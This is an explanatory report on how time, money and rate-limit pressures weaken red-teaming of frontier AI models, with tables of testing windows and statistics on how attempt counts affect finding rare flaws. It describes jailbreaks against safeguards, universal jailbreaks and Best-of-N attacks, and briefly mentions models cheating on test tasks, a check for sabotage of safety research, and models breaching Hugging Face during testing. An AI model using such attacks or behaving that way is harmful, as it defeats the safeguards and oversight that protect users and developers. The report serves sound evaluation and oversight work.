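# How budget and throughput pressure degrade adversarial evaluation of AI systems

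## What adversarial evaluation involves and which pressures act on it

Adversarial evaluation is testing that tries to make an AI system fail, misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities, so that its developer learns of a problem before an attacker or an ordinary user encounters it. Most of the industry calls it red-teaming, and the people or programs that carry out the attack are the red team. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces represented its own forces and red pieces the enemy. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using red teams to attack classified computer systems.

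Adversarial evaluation has two main aims, which call for different versions of the same model. One is to find out what the model can do, for instance whether it can break into a web server or talk a novice through growing a pathogen. The other is to find out whether its safeguards hold. A safeguard is any measure for stopping harmful use or behaviour, such as training the model to refuse or filtering its answers. To measure ability, testers want the safeguards removed, because a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that cannot do it. Developers sometimes supply a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse. To test the safeguards, testers need the protections that users will meet. Anthropic gave two government institutes the whole range, from unprotected to fully protected models. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with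 US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), this let testers build an attack on the unprotected model first and then work out how to get it past the defences.

Several kinds of tester carry out adversarial evaluations. Developers have their own red teams, which see a model first and can work where trade secrets or legal limits keep outsiders away. They also hire contractors and individual specialists. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes choosing people by subject, with natural science and cybersecurity among the priorities for the language model GPT-4, and disinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. Governments run institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both of which tested Anthropic's systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab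 hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. Crowdworkers write attacks for hourly or per-task pay, and bounty hunters earn a reward for each flaw a developer accepts. Any organisation outside the developer that tests its model is a third-party evaluator.

Programs now do much of the attacking too. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) covers 228 published exercises and methods, of which 190 automated the attack and 38 relied on people. This count includes only published work, and companies may buy a different mix.

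### The stages of an engagement

In a hypothetical engagement of ten working days, a developer gives a small outside team access to a model shortly before release. The team spends three days on setup, six on search and follow-up, and one on the report.

The host and the red team set the scope before testing starts. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), which compares AI red-teaming with the older practice in computer security, lists what they have to agree on: the goals, the threat model (who the imagined attacker is and what that attacker can do), the rules of engagement and the form of reporting. In the invented case, they agree to test whether the system helps with cyberattacks and whether its filter can be bypassed, so nobody will test for advice on self-harm.

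Feffer, Qian and colleagues tested how much a red team's instructions affect its findings. They took five real sets of instructions for human red teams and had a language model rewrite them to name three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. They then ran 22,500 automated attacks on five openly available models. Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with about 1.31 for changing the model under attack. The instructions therefore affected the findings nearly as much as the choice of model did, and an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms that its instructions never named. All the attackers were AI models, so the size of the effect with human testers is unknown.

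Access and setup fill days one to three. The developer issues credentials, and the team connects its test harness, the software that feeds tasks to the model and records what happens, then runs a few familiar tasks to check that the tools work. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into black-box (the tester sends queries and reads answers), grey-box (the tester also gets some view of the model's internals, or can train it further on chosen data) and white-box (full view and control). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that the developer mostly decides how much access outsiders get. The team also has to know which checkpoint, or saved version of the model, it has, since this may differ from the version finally released. Ahmad and colleagues point out that an early checkpoint without safeguards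 shows the raw risk, but the findings may be obsolete once the developer has improved the model or added protections.

Elicitation means using prompts, tools and repeated tries to get a model to perform as well as it can. It matters most under black-box access. Charnock and colleagues argue that queries alone cannot efficiently cover the possible inputs in that setting, and that the result depends heavily on the tester's technique. The ten-day plan sets aside no days for elicitation, which starts during setup and then takes time from the search.

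On days four to six, the invented team searches broadly, aiming to cover the whole of what *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) calls a system's "harm surface". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends starting with an attacking language model that generates candidate prompts in bulk, then bringing in human experts for the attacks that automated tools miss, particularly those that take several steps or depend on context. By the end of day six the team has forty leads, most of which will come to nothing.

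A lead is a hint of a flaw, such as a model half-answering a request it should refuse or a filter letting through one phrasing in thirty. On days seven to nine, the testers vary the wording, combine leads and check whether a trick that worked once works again on other topics. This work can turn a minor oddity into a serious finding. Anthropic describes government testers who started with a weak jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards) and used an automated system to refine it into an effective universal one. The company concludes that sustained work with the same testers turns up more complex flaws than single evaluations do. This is one developer's account of a partnership it values, with no comparison group, but it is consistent with how the testing proceeds, since each refinement needs the result of the one before.

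Evaluators also have to read transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote, which tools it used and what those tools returned. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reviews 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking exercises by agents built on nine models. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. Judged by pass rate alone, those attempts would have looked like inability. Pass rates can also overstate ability, because a model can cheat by reaching the answer in a way the task's designers never intended. CAISI (2025) looked for cheating but had too many models and benchmarks for people to read every transcript, so it had language models read them first, which makes the review depend on how well those models do it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an investigation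 of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which the evaluation group METR had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Day ten is for writing the report. OpenAI asks its red teamers to record each finding as a prompt and the model's response, with a category, a risk level and the reasons for that level. The developer can then turn the attacks into automatic tests for later versions. Outsiders may see little of this. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six well-known exercises and found that only half had led to published, specific examples of harmful behaviour.

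### Where time, price and volume bite

Three pressures act on this sequence. A time limit sets the testing window, the period in which evaluators can work on a model before a release or another deadline. Price pressure is clearest in a fixed-price engagement, a contract that pays the same sum however much effort goes into the evaluation. A throughput target is a required number of tests, prompts, reports or models handled in a given time.

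Time limits mainly shorten the search in the middle of an engagement, because setup and reporting take nearly as long in a short engagement as in a long one. In the invented case, if the credentials arrive two days late, the window shrinks by a fifth but the search shrinks by a third, from six days to four. If the developer instead halves the window to five days, setup and reporting still take four, leaving one day for the search. A team that has tested the same developer's models before can set up faster, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Follow-up is affected most, since it comes last and can't begin until the broad search has found something to follow.

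Price affects scoping, when the contractor decides how many kinds of harm the fee will cover and whom to send. It also affects follow-up, because under a fixed price every extra day spent on a doubtful lead reduces the contractor's margin. It can also affect elicitation, because repeated tries and long runs add computing costs. Ahmad and colleagues concede that external red-teaming of the kind OpenAI practises takes so much time and money that poorer organisations may be unable to do it at scale.

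Throughput targets favor work that is easy to count. A tester can send five hundred prompts in a morning or spend three days turning one odd response into a working attack, and a target counted in prompts rewards the first. Targets also put pressure on transcript checking, because more attempts produce more transcripts to read, and reading them doesn't add to the number of attempts.

These pressures matter more because thin testing is hard to detect. If two teams each report no serious flaws in the same model, the client reads the same result even if one team investigated all forty of its leads and the other had a day and investigated three. Anyone can rerun an attack to confirm a flaw that a tester found, but the report contains no evidence of a flaw that the testers missed. That flaw may surface months after release or never. Even if it does surface, the developer will struggle to tell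 whether the testers should have caught it, because by then the model may have changed and attackers may have learned a new technique. A team that skimps on testing therefore gets little corrective feedback, and a manager who sees two clean reports has some reason to prefer the cheaper evaluation.

Stating how much effort went into each evaluation would help readers tell the reports apart. The 2024 survey by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues lists questions for anyone running an exercise, including how much time, computing, money and expert help it used. In the survey's six cases, organisers usually disclosed costs when they had used paid crowds, but did not when they had used subject experts.

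Other industries have faced this problem for longer. Resilience engineering studies how organisations stay safe while trying to deliver on time and within budget. It took shape in the early 2000s among researchers who looked at everyday work in aviation, hospitals and power plants as well as at accidents. One of its founders, Erik Hollnagel, described an efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, in which people constantly balance finishing work against doing it carefully, and their shortcuts usually do no harm. Production pressure is the pressure from schedules and budgets to take those shortcuts. The field also studies the sacrifice decision, in which someone gives up time, output or money to reduce risk. On this view, an aircraft inspector and an AI red team are in similar positions, because both search under a deadline for something that is probably not there, and both can report finding nothing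 without having looked very hard.

### Where the comparison with inspection is weak

Attackers adapt to testing, unlike a crack in an aircraft wing, which stays where it is whichever part is inspected. They study the defences and look for whatever the last round of testing left open. Anthropic's government testers likewise found jailbreaks tailored to its particular filters. A pass in adversarial evaluation therefore covers the attacks that somebody had thought of by a certain date. Airport baggage screening is a closer comparison than most inspection work, because smugglers adapt too.

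The system under test also changes. Developers update models after release, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that a system which passes at deployment may fail after a model upgrade. It recommends that developers red-team continuously, trying new attacks and rerunning every known attack before each release. Rerunning known attacks takes less work than finding new ones, but on its own it guards only against attacks already found. Models also change before release, which makes longer evaluation windows a trade-off. Charnock and colleagues note that over twenty business days, a model may change so much that the version evaluators tested is too different from the one the developer ships.

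The most serious difference is probably the lack of an agreed standard for what counts as a defect. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. They then applied eight common automated judges to the same 1,040 responses from two models under attack. The measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and model. All eight judges agreed on 928 responses, nearly all of them failed attacks. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that a human annotator had marked as successful attacks. The researchers used only one annotator and treat the labels as a reference point, not as the truth.

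Measurement problems begin before anyone picks a judge. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that studies often start with a loose idea of "safety" and report success rates without saying what the rates measure. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of attack prompts, and conclude that choices about these collections define what counts as harmful rather than discover it. An airline can plant a known crack and count how many inspectors find it, but two competent checkers may disagree about whether a chatbot's joke about a fake news story is harmful at all. The difficulty is smaller in tests of ability with a definite answer, such as AISI's hacking exercises, where the agent either solves the task or does not.

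## How much time, access and money evaluators get

The ten working days of the invented engagement are close to what a well-placed outside evaluator gets in practice. METR had ten working days with Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026. AISI had three with an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. In one of the more generous cases, METR received its first version of OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before release.

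If developers publish such figures at all, they do so in system cards, the documents on testing and safety that accompany a new model. Evaluators sometimes publish their own reports. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected figures from both up to April 2026. An AI model did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it and advises readers to consult the originals. Most entries quote the supporting line from their source, and two match a second source. METR's own report gives the same figure for GPT-4.5, one week, and Charnock and colleagues also put the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at less than a week.

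The figures for summer 2026 come directly from the developer, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, and its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September. In each pair, Fable is the public version with extra safeguards, and Mythos is the same model with fewer safeguards for vetted users. One row records a refusal of access, reported by Ticong (2026) in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* and by ITPro in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, both citing the Financial Times.

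| Model and release | Evaluator | Time disclosed | What the figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | About 7 months | From the start of recruiting to launch; time per tester not stated | miclchen |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" | Black-box access to one checkpoint | miclchen |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Red teamers | About 2.5 months | Part of the programme before launch, inferred from dates | miclchen |
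| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 12 days | First access to end of testing | miclchen |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | First access to end of testing | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | Period in which METR did most of the work | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Access to an earlier checkpoint | METR; miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks | Length of the work; OpenAI and METR differ | miclchen |
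| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | Length of the work; first access came 4 weeks before release | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI; Apollo Research | Under 1 week each | Time to evaluate | Charnock and colleagues; miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | Length of the work | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | Length of testing | miclchen |
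| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week | Window, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming in it | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | Working time | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week | Window | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Calendar dates of testing, two checkpoints | miclchen |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | AISI | A few hours, then about 2 days | Testing of safeguards up to an interim report; work went on after release | Anthropic |
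| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | API access | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours | Hours of red-teaming | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | AISI | None | Anthropic declined pre-release testing | Ticong; ITPro |

The table stops in September 2026 and leaves out Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, the newest models from the three companies.

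### Calendar access and working time

A week of access includes at most five working days. Automated tests can run through weekends and holidays, but people still have to read the transcripts. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for biological risks from Thursday 2 April to Thursday 9 April 2026, a period that spanned Easter and included six weekdays, one of them Good Friday.

Access also begins before testing does, and often continues past the point where testing is useful. miclchen cautions that access seven days before a launch does not mean seven days of evaluation. Findings that arrive on launch day are of little use to a developer deciding whether to launch, so the evaluator has to finish early. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the model's release on 7 August. It gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August and described its evaluation as three weeks long.

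For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's system card lists an evaluation period of 15 days, while METR's report lists three weeks. These may be the same period, since three weeks contain 15 working days. If OpenAI meant calendar days, the figures differ by six days, a large gap for such a short period.

Hours worked measure effort better than days of access do, but developers disclose them less often. The contractor Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours attacking the safeguards of Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests, or about 88 an hour. Those hours amount to a little under two weeks of work for one full-time tester, or one week for two, and Anthropic doesn't say how many people took part. In June, another contractor, 10a Labs, had spent about 20 hours trying to make a model with very similar safeguards write ransomware.

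Anthropic also ran a public bounty on those safeguards, but with the older Claude Opus 4.8 behind them. It drew about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of effort. A private competition on Fable itself received only 2,000 submissions, which Anthropic attributes partly to the programme's short duration. Participants could not use the API, which ruled out heavily automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after the safeguards blocked it. Nobody broke the safeguards in the private competition, but 2,000 attempts under those restrictions are weaker evidence than the figure of 100,000 suggests. Anthropic continued the private competition as hourly-paid work, because the task was so hard that participants might have left if they were not paid for failed attempts.

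AISI's test of the Fable 5 safeguards shows how much a few days of testing can change the results. Within hours, its red team had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, the jailbreak also worked some of the time on tasks in which the model uses tools over several steps. When AISI reported its results, it could not reliably get the model to complete long tasks, and it was still modifying the attack when Anthropic released the model. It described the results as interim and from a "compressed testing window". Anthropic expects these safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but AISI had tested them for only about two days and a few hours, which is barely long enough to start checking that.

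### Whether windows are shrinking

METR provides the best series, because the same group tested models from two developers over two years. Its time with models rose through the summer of 2025 and then fell, but ended above where it started, so the figures do not show a steady decline. METR had 12 days and 6 days with the two o1 models in September 2024, about a week with each of two models in February 2025, 15 days or more with o3, and three weeks with GPT-5. It then had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and ten business days (also two weeks) with Mythos 5.1. Among windows for a single named evaluator, the three weeks with GPT-5 came closest to the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate in most cases.

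AISI's time with Anthropic's models looks worse. It had under a week in September 2025, eight days in November, three working days in February 2026, two days and some hours before its interim report in June, and no time before the September release. The June figure covers only the test of Fable 5's safeguards. AISI separately tested the model's hacking ability and checked for signs that it would sabotage safety research, so its total time with the model was longer. Five figures of different kinds are weak evidence of a trend, and CAISI reported a one-week window for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

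The apparent drop from months to days comes mostly from the long periods at the top of the table, which cover whole testing programmes. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before launch, but how long each expert had the model is not public. For GPT-4o, testers worked on successive snapshots over the course of the programme. A fair comparison would be with whole programmes today. For GPT-5, Microsoft's red team alone spent several weeks testing multiple checkpoints with more than 70 experts, although Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor and so not really a third party.

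Companies disclose testing conditions selectively, which limits any estimate of what evaluators get. miclchen includes only models with a stated or approximate testing duration and warns that many others had outside testing for an undisclosed time. The only Google row, from early 2024, has no number. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, its equivalent of a system card. A spokesperson said that testing had taken place before release and that the document was "forthcoming". When Google released Gemini 3, the blogger thezvi complained that the company had not named its outside testers, who could otherwise have confirmed its account.

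The gaps could bias the picture in either direction. Developers have more reason to publish the length of an evaluation window when it is long. But evaluators are more likely to mention time when they had too little, and several of the quoted lines come from passages explaining the limits of their results. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues saw recent evaluations getting somewhat longer and still concluded that outside evaluators typically get days rather than weeks.

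### The Financial Times report and OpenAI's reply

The best-known claim that testing time has shrunk concerns OpenAI. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had tested GPT-4 for six months but was now giving testers only days. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, some had less than a week, and one current tester said "this is when we should be more cautious, not less". Sources told the newspaper that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

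The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI had committed to a kind of test for biological misuse but had run it only on older, less capable models. In these tests, the developer trains a model further on specialised data, with help from outside experts, to see how dangerous it could become. The safety report for o3-mini included such a result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints that it then developed further.

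OpenAI replied that automated testing had made it more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It said that no common standard required the further training, and that the company followed best practice and documented what it did.

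Comparing six months with a few days probably exaggerates the change, because the first figure appears to be the length of a whole programme and the second the time individual testers had. METR had at least 15 days with o3 that same month, but testers can get different amounts of time with the same model, so this does not contradict people who had less than a week. The complaint about biological tests is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on how anyone counts days.

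OpenAI's point about automation is stronger now. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreak prompts written by attacking models such as the company's GPT-Red. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of the model's training. A program can send more attacks in a day than a human team can in months, so a shorter evaluation no longer has to mean fewer attempts. But OpenAI owns those programs and the computers they run on, and an outside group with one week to test benefits from automation only as far as its access allows.

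### Shared endpoints and rate limits

Fifteen months later, in July 2026, evaluators were making similar complaints about the industry as a whole. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes testers who said they were getting far less time before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. These are recollections without figures, but they come from people who do the work, and they fit AISI's experience that year.

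Axios also reports that rate limits restrict how much testing evaluators can do in the days they have. Researchers often reach an unreleased model through one API endpoint, the address to which their software sends requests, and share it with other testers. The rate limit caps how many requests or how much text the endpoint will handle in a given time. Testers hit the cap quickly and then cannot run large or thorough evaluations before the release.

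Suppose an evaluator wants ten tries at each of 100 tasks, and each try takes two hours. If the endpoint can run 20 tries at once, the 1,000 tries take 100 hours, or a little over four days. If four testers share the endpoint equally, each can run only five tries at once, and the same work takes 400 hours, or nearly 17 days. That is longer than most of the windows in the table, so the evaluator would have to cut tasks or tries, and readers couldn't tell this from the published window.

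Charnock and colleagues say that outsiders without early access have to test the public product, where rate limits may leave them with too few runs for a statistically significant result, while safeguards hide what the model could otherwise do. For a pre-release test, a reader therefore needs to know the rate limit and how many teams shared it, as well as how many days of access the evaluators had.

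### The cost of hard tests

Money is scarcest before the evaluation window opens, when someone has to build the tests. Many existing tests are too easy for current models. Cisco, the networking company, told Axios that it had built an internal benchmark for its new security models because no available benchmark measured them well enough. Its chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, described "a crisis in benchmarking" and suggested that if every model scores 95%, companies may be training on the test. Harder replacements also use more computing power per run.

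Anthropic's system cards show how quickly a test can stop being useful. The company used to rule out dangerous skill at AI research with a set of automated research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them could not speed up such research much. Mythos 5 passed the thresholds for top human performance on all but one of the tasks. Anthropic then stopped counting the set as evidence in its risk assessment and did not run it on Mythos 5.1.

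METR had the same difficulty with Mythos 5. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, a minimal set meant to give a quick upper limit on ability, but could not establish that limit. It told Anthropic that it would need to develop more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone, and that a more confident assessment would take "more time, evaluations, and information from the model developer". An evaluator can hardly write and check dozens of such tasks in a two-week window, so a longer window helps only if someone has already paid for the tasks. Apollo Research offered no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, partly because the experiments would have taken too long to develop.

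The cost of cybersecurity evaluation is unusually visible. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that it had been asked to build a harder version of a popular benchmark, in which models must find and exploit serious unpublished vulnerabilities. Published flaws may appear in a model's training data, so success on them would show memory more than skill. Canal said that doing this responsibly means buying information about zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker, on the market where exploits are sold. Each can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments bid against him. Twenty would cost $1–2 million before EquiStamp had written any code, and each would lose its value as a test once the flaw became public.

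One AI company dismissed the problem and told Canal that its model could find new vulnerabilities by itself on the open internet. That would save the purchase price but expose other people's systems to the test. The danger was real, since OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face during safety testing a week before the Axios article.

### Why voluntary access weakens an evaluator's position

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access to their private models voluntarily, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side". He said short windows, limited API access and expensive benchmarks all felt "downstream of this problem". His explanation fits the short windows and limited access better than the expensive benchmarks, because a zero-day would cost as much even if the law required developers to give evaluators access. Such a law could also settle who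 pays, though.

Evaluators negotiate from a weak position because they lose more than developers do if the two fail to agree on terms. The developer can still release on schedule and cite its own tests or another evaluator's. The evaluator has nothing to test and may also lose access to the next model, and its usefulness to funders and governments depends on seeing models early. Even if the developer makes no threat, the evaluator therefore has reason to accept five days when it wanted fifteen. Disputing the wording of a report carries the same risk of losing access.

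METR disclosed some of the terms it accepted for its GPT-5 evaluation. It worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and because it had received sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the published report. METR said none of the other reports on its website had needed such approval. It presumably got wider access to confidential material in exchange for accepting these terms. METR gave no indication that OpenAI changed its findings, but readers can't tell whether it would have written the same report without the approval requirement.

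Government backing does not guarantee evaluators access either. AISI had tested Anthropic's models for more than a year when the company refused to let it test Mythos 5.1 before release. According to ITPro, similar American organisations did get access, and the refusal prompted fears of a "protectionist" trend among US developers. People familiar with the matter said it caused concern within the British government and at AISI. The decision also had a political background that had little to do with the quality of AISI's work. In June, the United States had temporarily imposed export restrictions that effectively barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

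Developers' written policies leave them similar freedom. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for outside involvement "where required or appropriate". OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited researchers to apply by 10 January 2025 for early use of its next models, and described the programme as an addition to its formal safety testing. Researchers could propose what to study, but OpenAI decided whom to admit. Even developers willing to allow outside testing tend to fit it around a launch date. Anthropic described the arrangement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice", with "very rapid turnaround".

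Developers have reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues list the risk that outsiders leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards, and the staff time needed to supervise them. They think companies can manage both with methods other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and a dedicated liaison. Evaluators have also raised concerns about limited time despite depending on developers. Anthropic included AISI's remark about a compressed testing window and METR's request for more time in its own system card, though a company intent on flattering reports would have left them out. These remarks came too late to change the terms of the tests they described, and neither delayed the release.

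Some evaluators would move testing to an earlier stage. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that public release "is just no longer the important barrier for harm", since a capable model with bad aims could already do damage during training or internal tests. Outside evaluators would then need access to unfinished models that a developer may never release, and they have a weaker claim to those than to a product about to go on sale.

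## How the chance of finding a flaw depends on the number of attempts

A language model's answers vary from one try to the next, so an attack that fails nine times may work on the tenth. A red team's chance of finding a flaw therefore depends on how many attempts it makes, and short testing periods and rate limits both reduce that number. Making fewer attempts greatly lowers the chance of finding rare flaws but has little effect on the chance of finding common ones.

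### Attempts with a fixed success rate

Suppose that each attempt triggers a flaw with probability p, the per-attempt success rate, and that the outcome of one attempt has no effect on the others. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)², and all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The team finds the flaw unless every attempt fails, so its chance of at least one success is:

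1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of an attack that works 1% of the time. Over 90 attempts, its chance of working at least once is about 60%, although no single attempt is more effective. They also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model, without any jailbreak. A judge scored how specific and convincing the answers were. It counted no successes when the model answered each request once, but a success on half of the requests when the model answered each one 100 times.

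Now take an invented model with three flaws, whose per-attempt success rates are 5%, 0.5% and 0.05%.

| Flaw | Per-attempt success rate | Chance of finding it in 1,000 attempts | Chance in 100 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance | Expected successes in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 5% | Almost 100% | 99% | 59 | 50,000 |
| Uncommon | 0.5% | 99% | 39% | 598 | 5,000 |
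| Rare | 0.05% | 39% | 5% | 5,990 | 500 |

If a budget cut reduces attempts from 1,000 to 100, the team will still almost certainly find the common flaw. Its chance of finding the uncommon one falls from 99% to 39%, and its chance of finding the rare one from 39% to 5%. A manager who judged the cut by the common flaw would see almost no loss. For rare flaws, the chance of discovery is close to n times p, so cutting attempts tenfold cuts the chance nearly tenfold.

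A model faces far more attempts after release. In a million attempts of the same kind, the rare flaw would appear about 500 times. If attackers made only 1,000 such attempts a day, it would appear every other day on average, though a red team with 100 attempts had a 95% chance of missing it. Only a small share of conversations are attempts to trigger the flaw, but a widely used model has a very large number of conversations.

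### What a clean result rules out

Testers don't know p in advance. Often they have only a run of n attempts without a success, and want to know how high p could still be. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, written for surgeons, credits the statistician Hanley with stating it in a 1983 paper about operations in which nothing had yet gone wrong. If none of n patients has had a complication, one can be 95% confident that the complication rate is at most 3/n, meaning that if the true rate were higher, n patients in a row would avoid complications less than 5% of the time.

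A hundred failed attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 3%, and a thousand with up to 0.3%. Ruling out a flaw that only 0.05% of attempts would find takes about 6,000 failed attempts. The 2,000 failed submissions in Anthropic's private competition on Fable are compatible with a rate of up to 0.15%. At that rate, the 100,000 attempts in the company's public bounty would have produced about 150 successes. The 0.15% bound applies only to people working under the competition's restrictions.

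The rule also assumes that testers notice every success. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing drug safety, recommends the rule for samples above 30, but only after reviewers consider how thorough the methods for detecting harm were. In AI testing, an automated judge usually decides whether an attack succeeded. If the judge misses half of the successful attacks, the upper limit doubles to 6/n. Repetition also magnifies the opposite mistake. A judge that wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successes will flag 63% of harmless requests if the model answers each one 100 times.

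A test that finds no flaw also provides little evidence about attacks of a different kind. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the safeguards of four leading models for the research nonprofit FAR.AI. They assembled 1,000 attacks at random, mostly from publicly known techniques, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 from the same techniques. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three quarters of the harmful requests in one of five subject areas.

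The random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's set, half the size, included 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Expertise raised the success rate per attack from 6.3% to 77% on Grok and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini. At those rates, ten random attacks on Gemini have a 17% chance of including a universal jailbreak, while ten of the expert's attacks have a more than 99% chance. The number of attempts in a report therefore means little unless the reader also knows who chose the attacks and how.

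Neither set produced a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The parts can be combined in more than 100 million ways. If the 1,000 random attacks were representative, then by the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the combinations could still work, which would be about 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

### Requests of unequal difficulty

So far p has been the same for every request, but a model may answer one harmful request one try in three and refuse another thousands of times. Forecasts based on the average rate can then be very wrong. Suppose the average success rate over a set of requests is 1%. If every request has that rate, 100 tries at each will succeed at least once on about 63% of them. If one request in a hundred always succeeds and the others never do, 100 tries at each will succeed on only 1% of them, the same as one try would.

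Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation. In a Best-of-N attack, the attacker tries each request up to N times and needs only one success. The researchers give each request its own success rate and assume that these rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. A small α means that many requests have rates very close to zero. Averaging the chance of N failures over all the requests gives, for large N:

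share of requests broken ≈ 1 − C / Nᵅ, where C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. Because of the Nᵅ term, the unbroken share shrinks only as a power of N, whereas under a single fixed rate it would shrink exponentially. Ten times as many attempts leave a tenth as many requests unbroken if α is 1, but about 40% as many if α is 0.4. In the second case, an evaluator needs far more attempts to break the most resistant requests.

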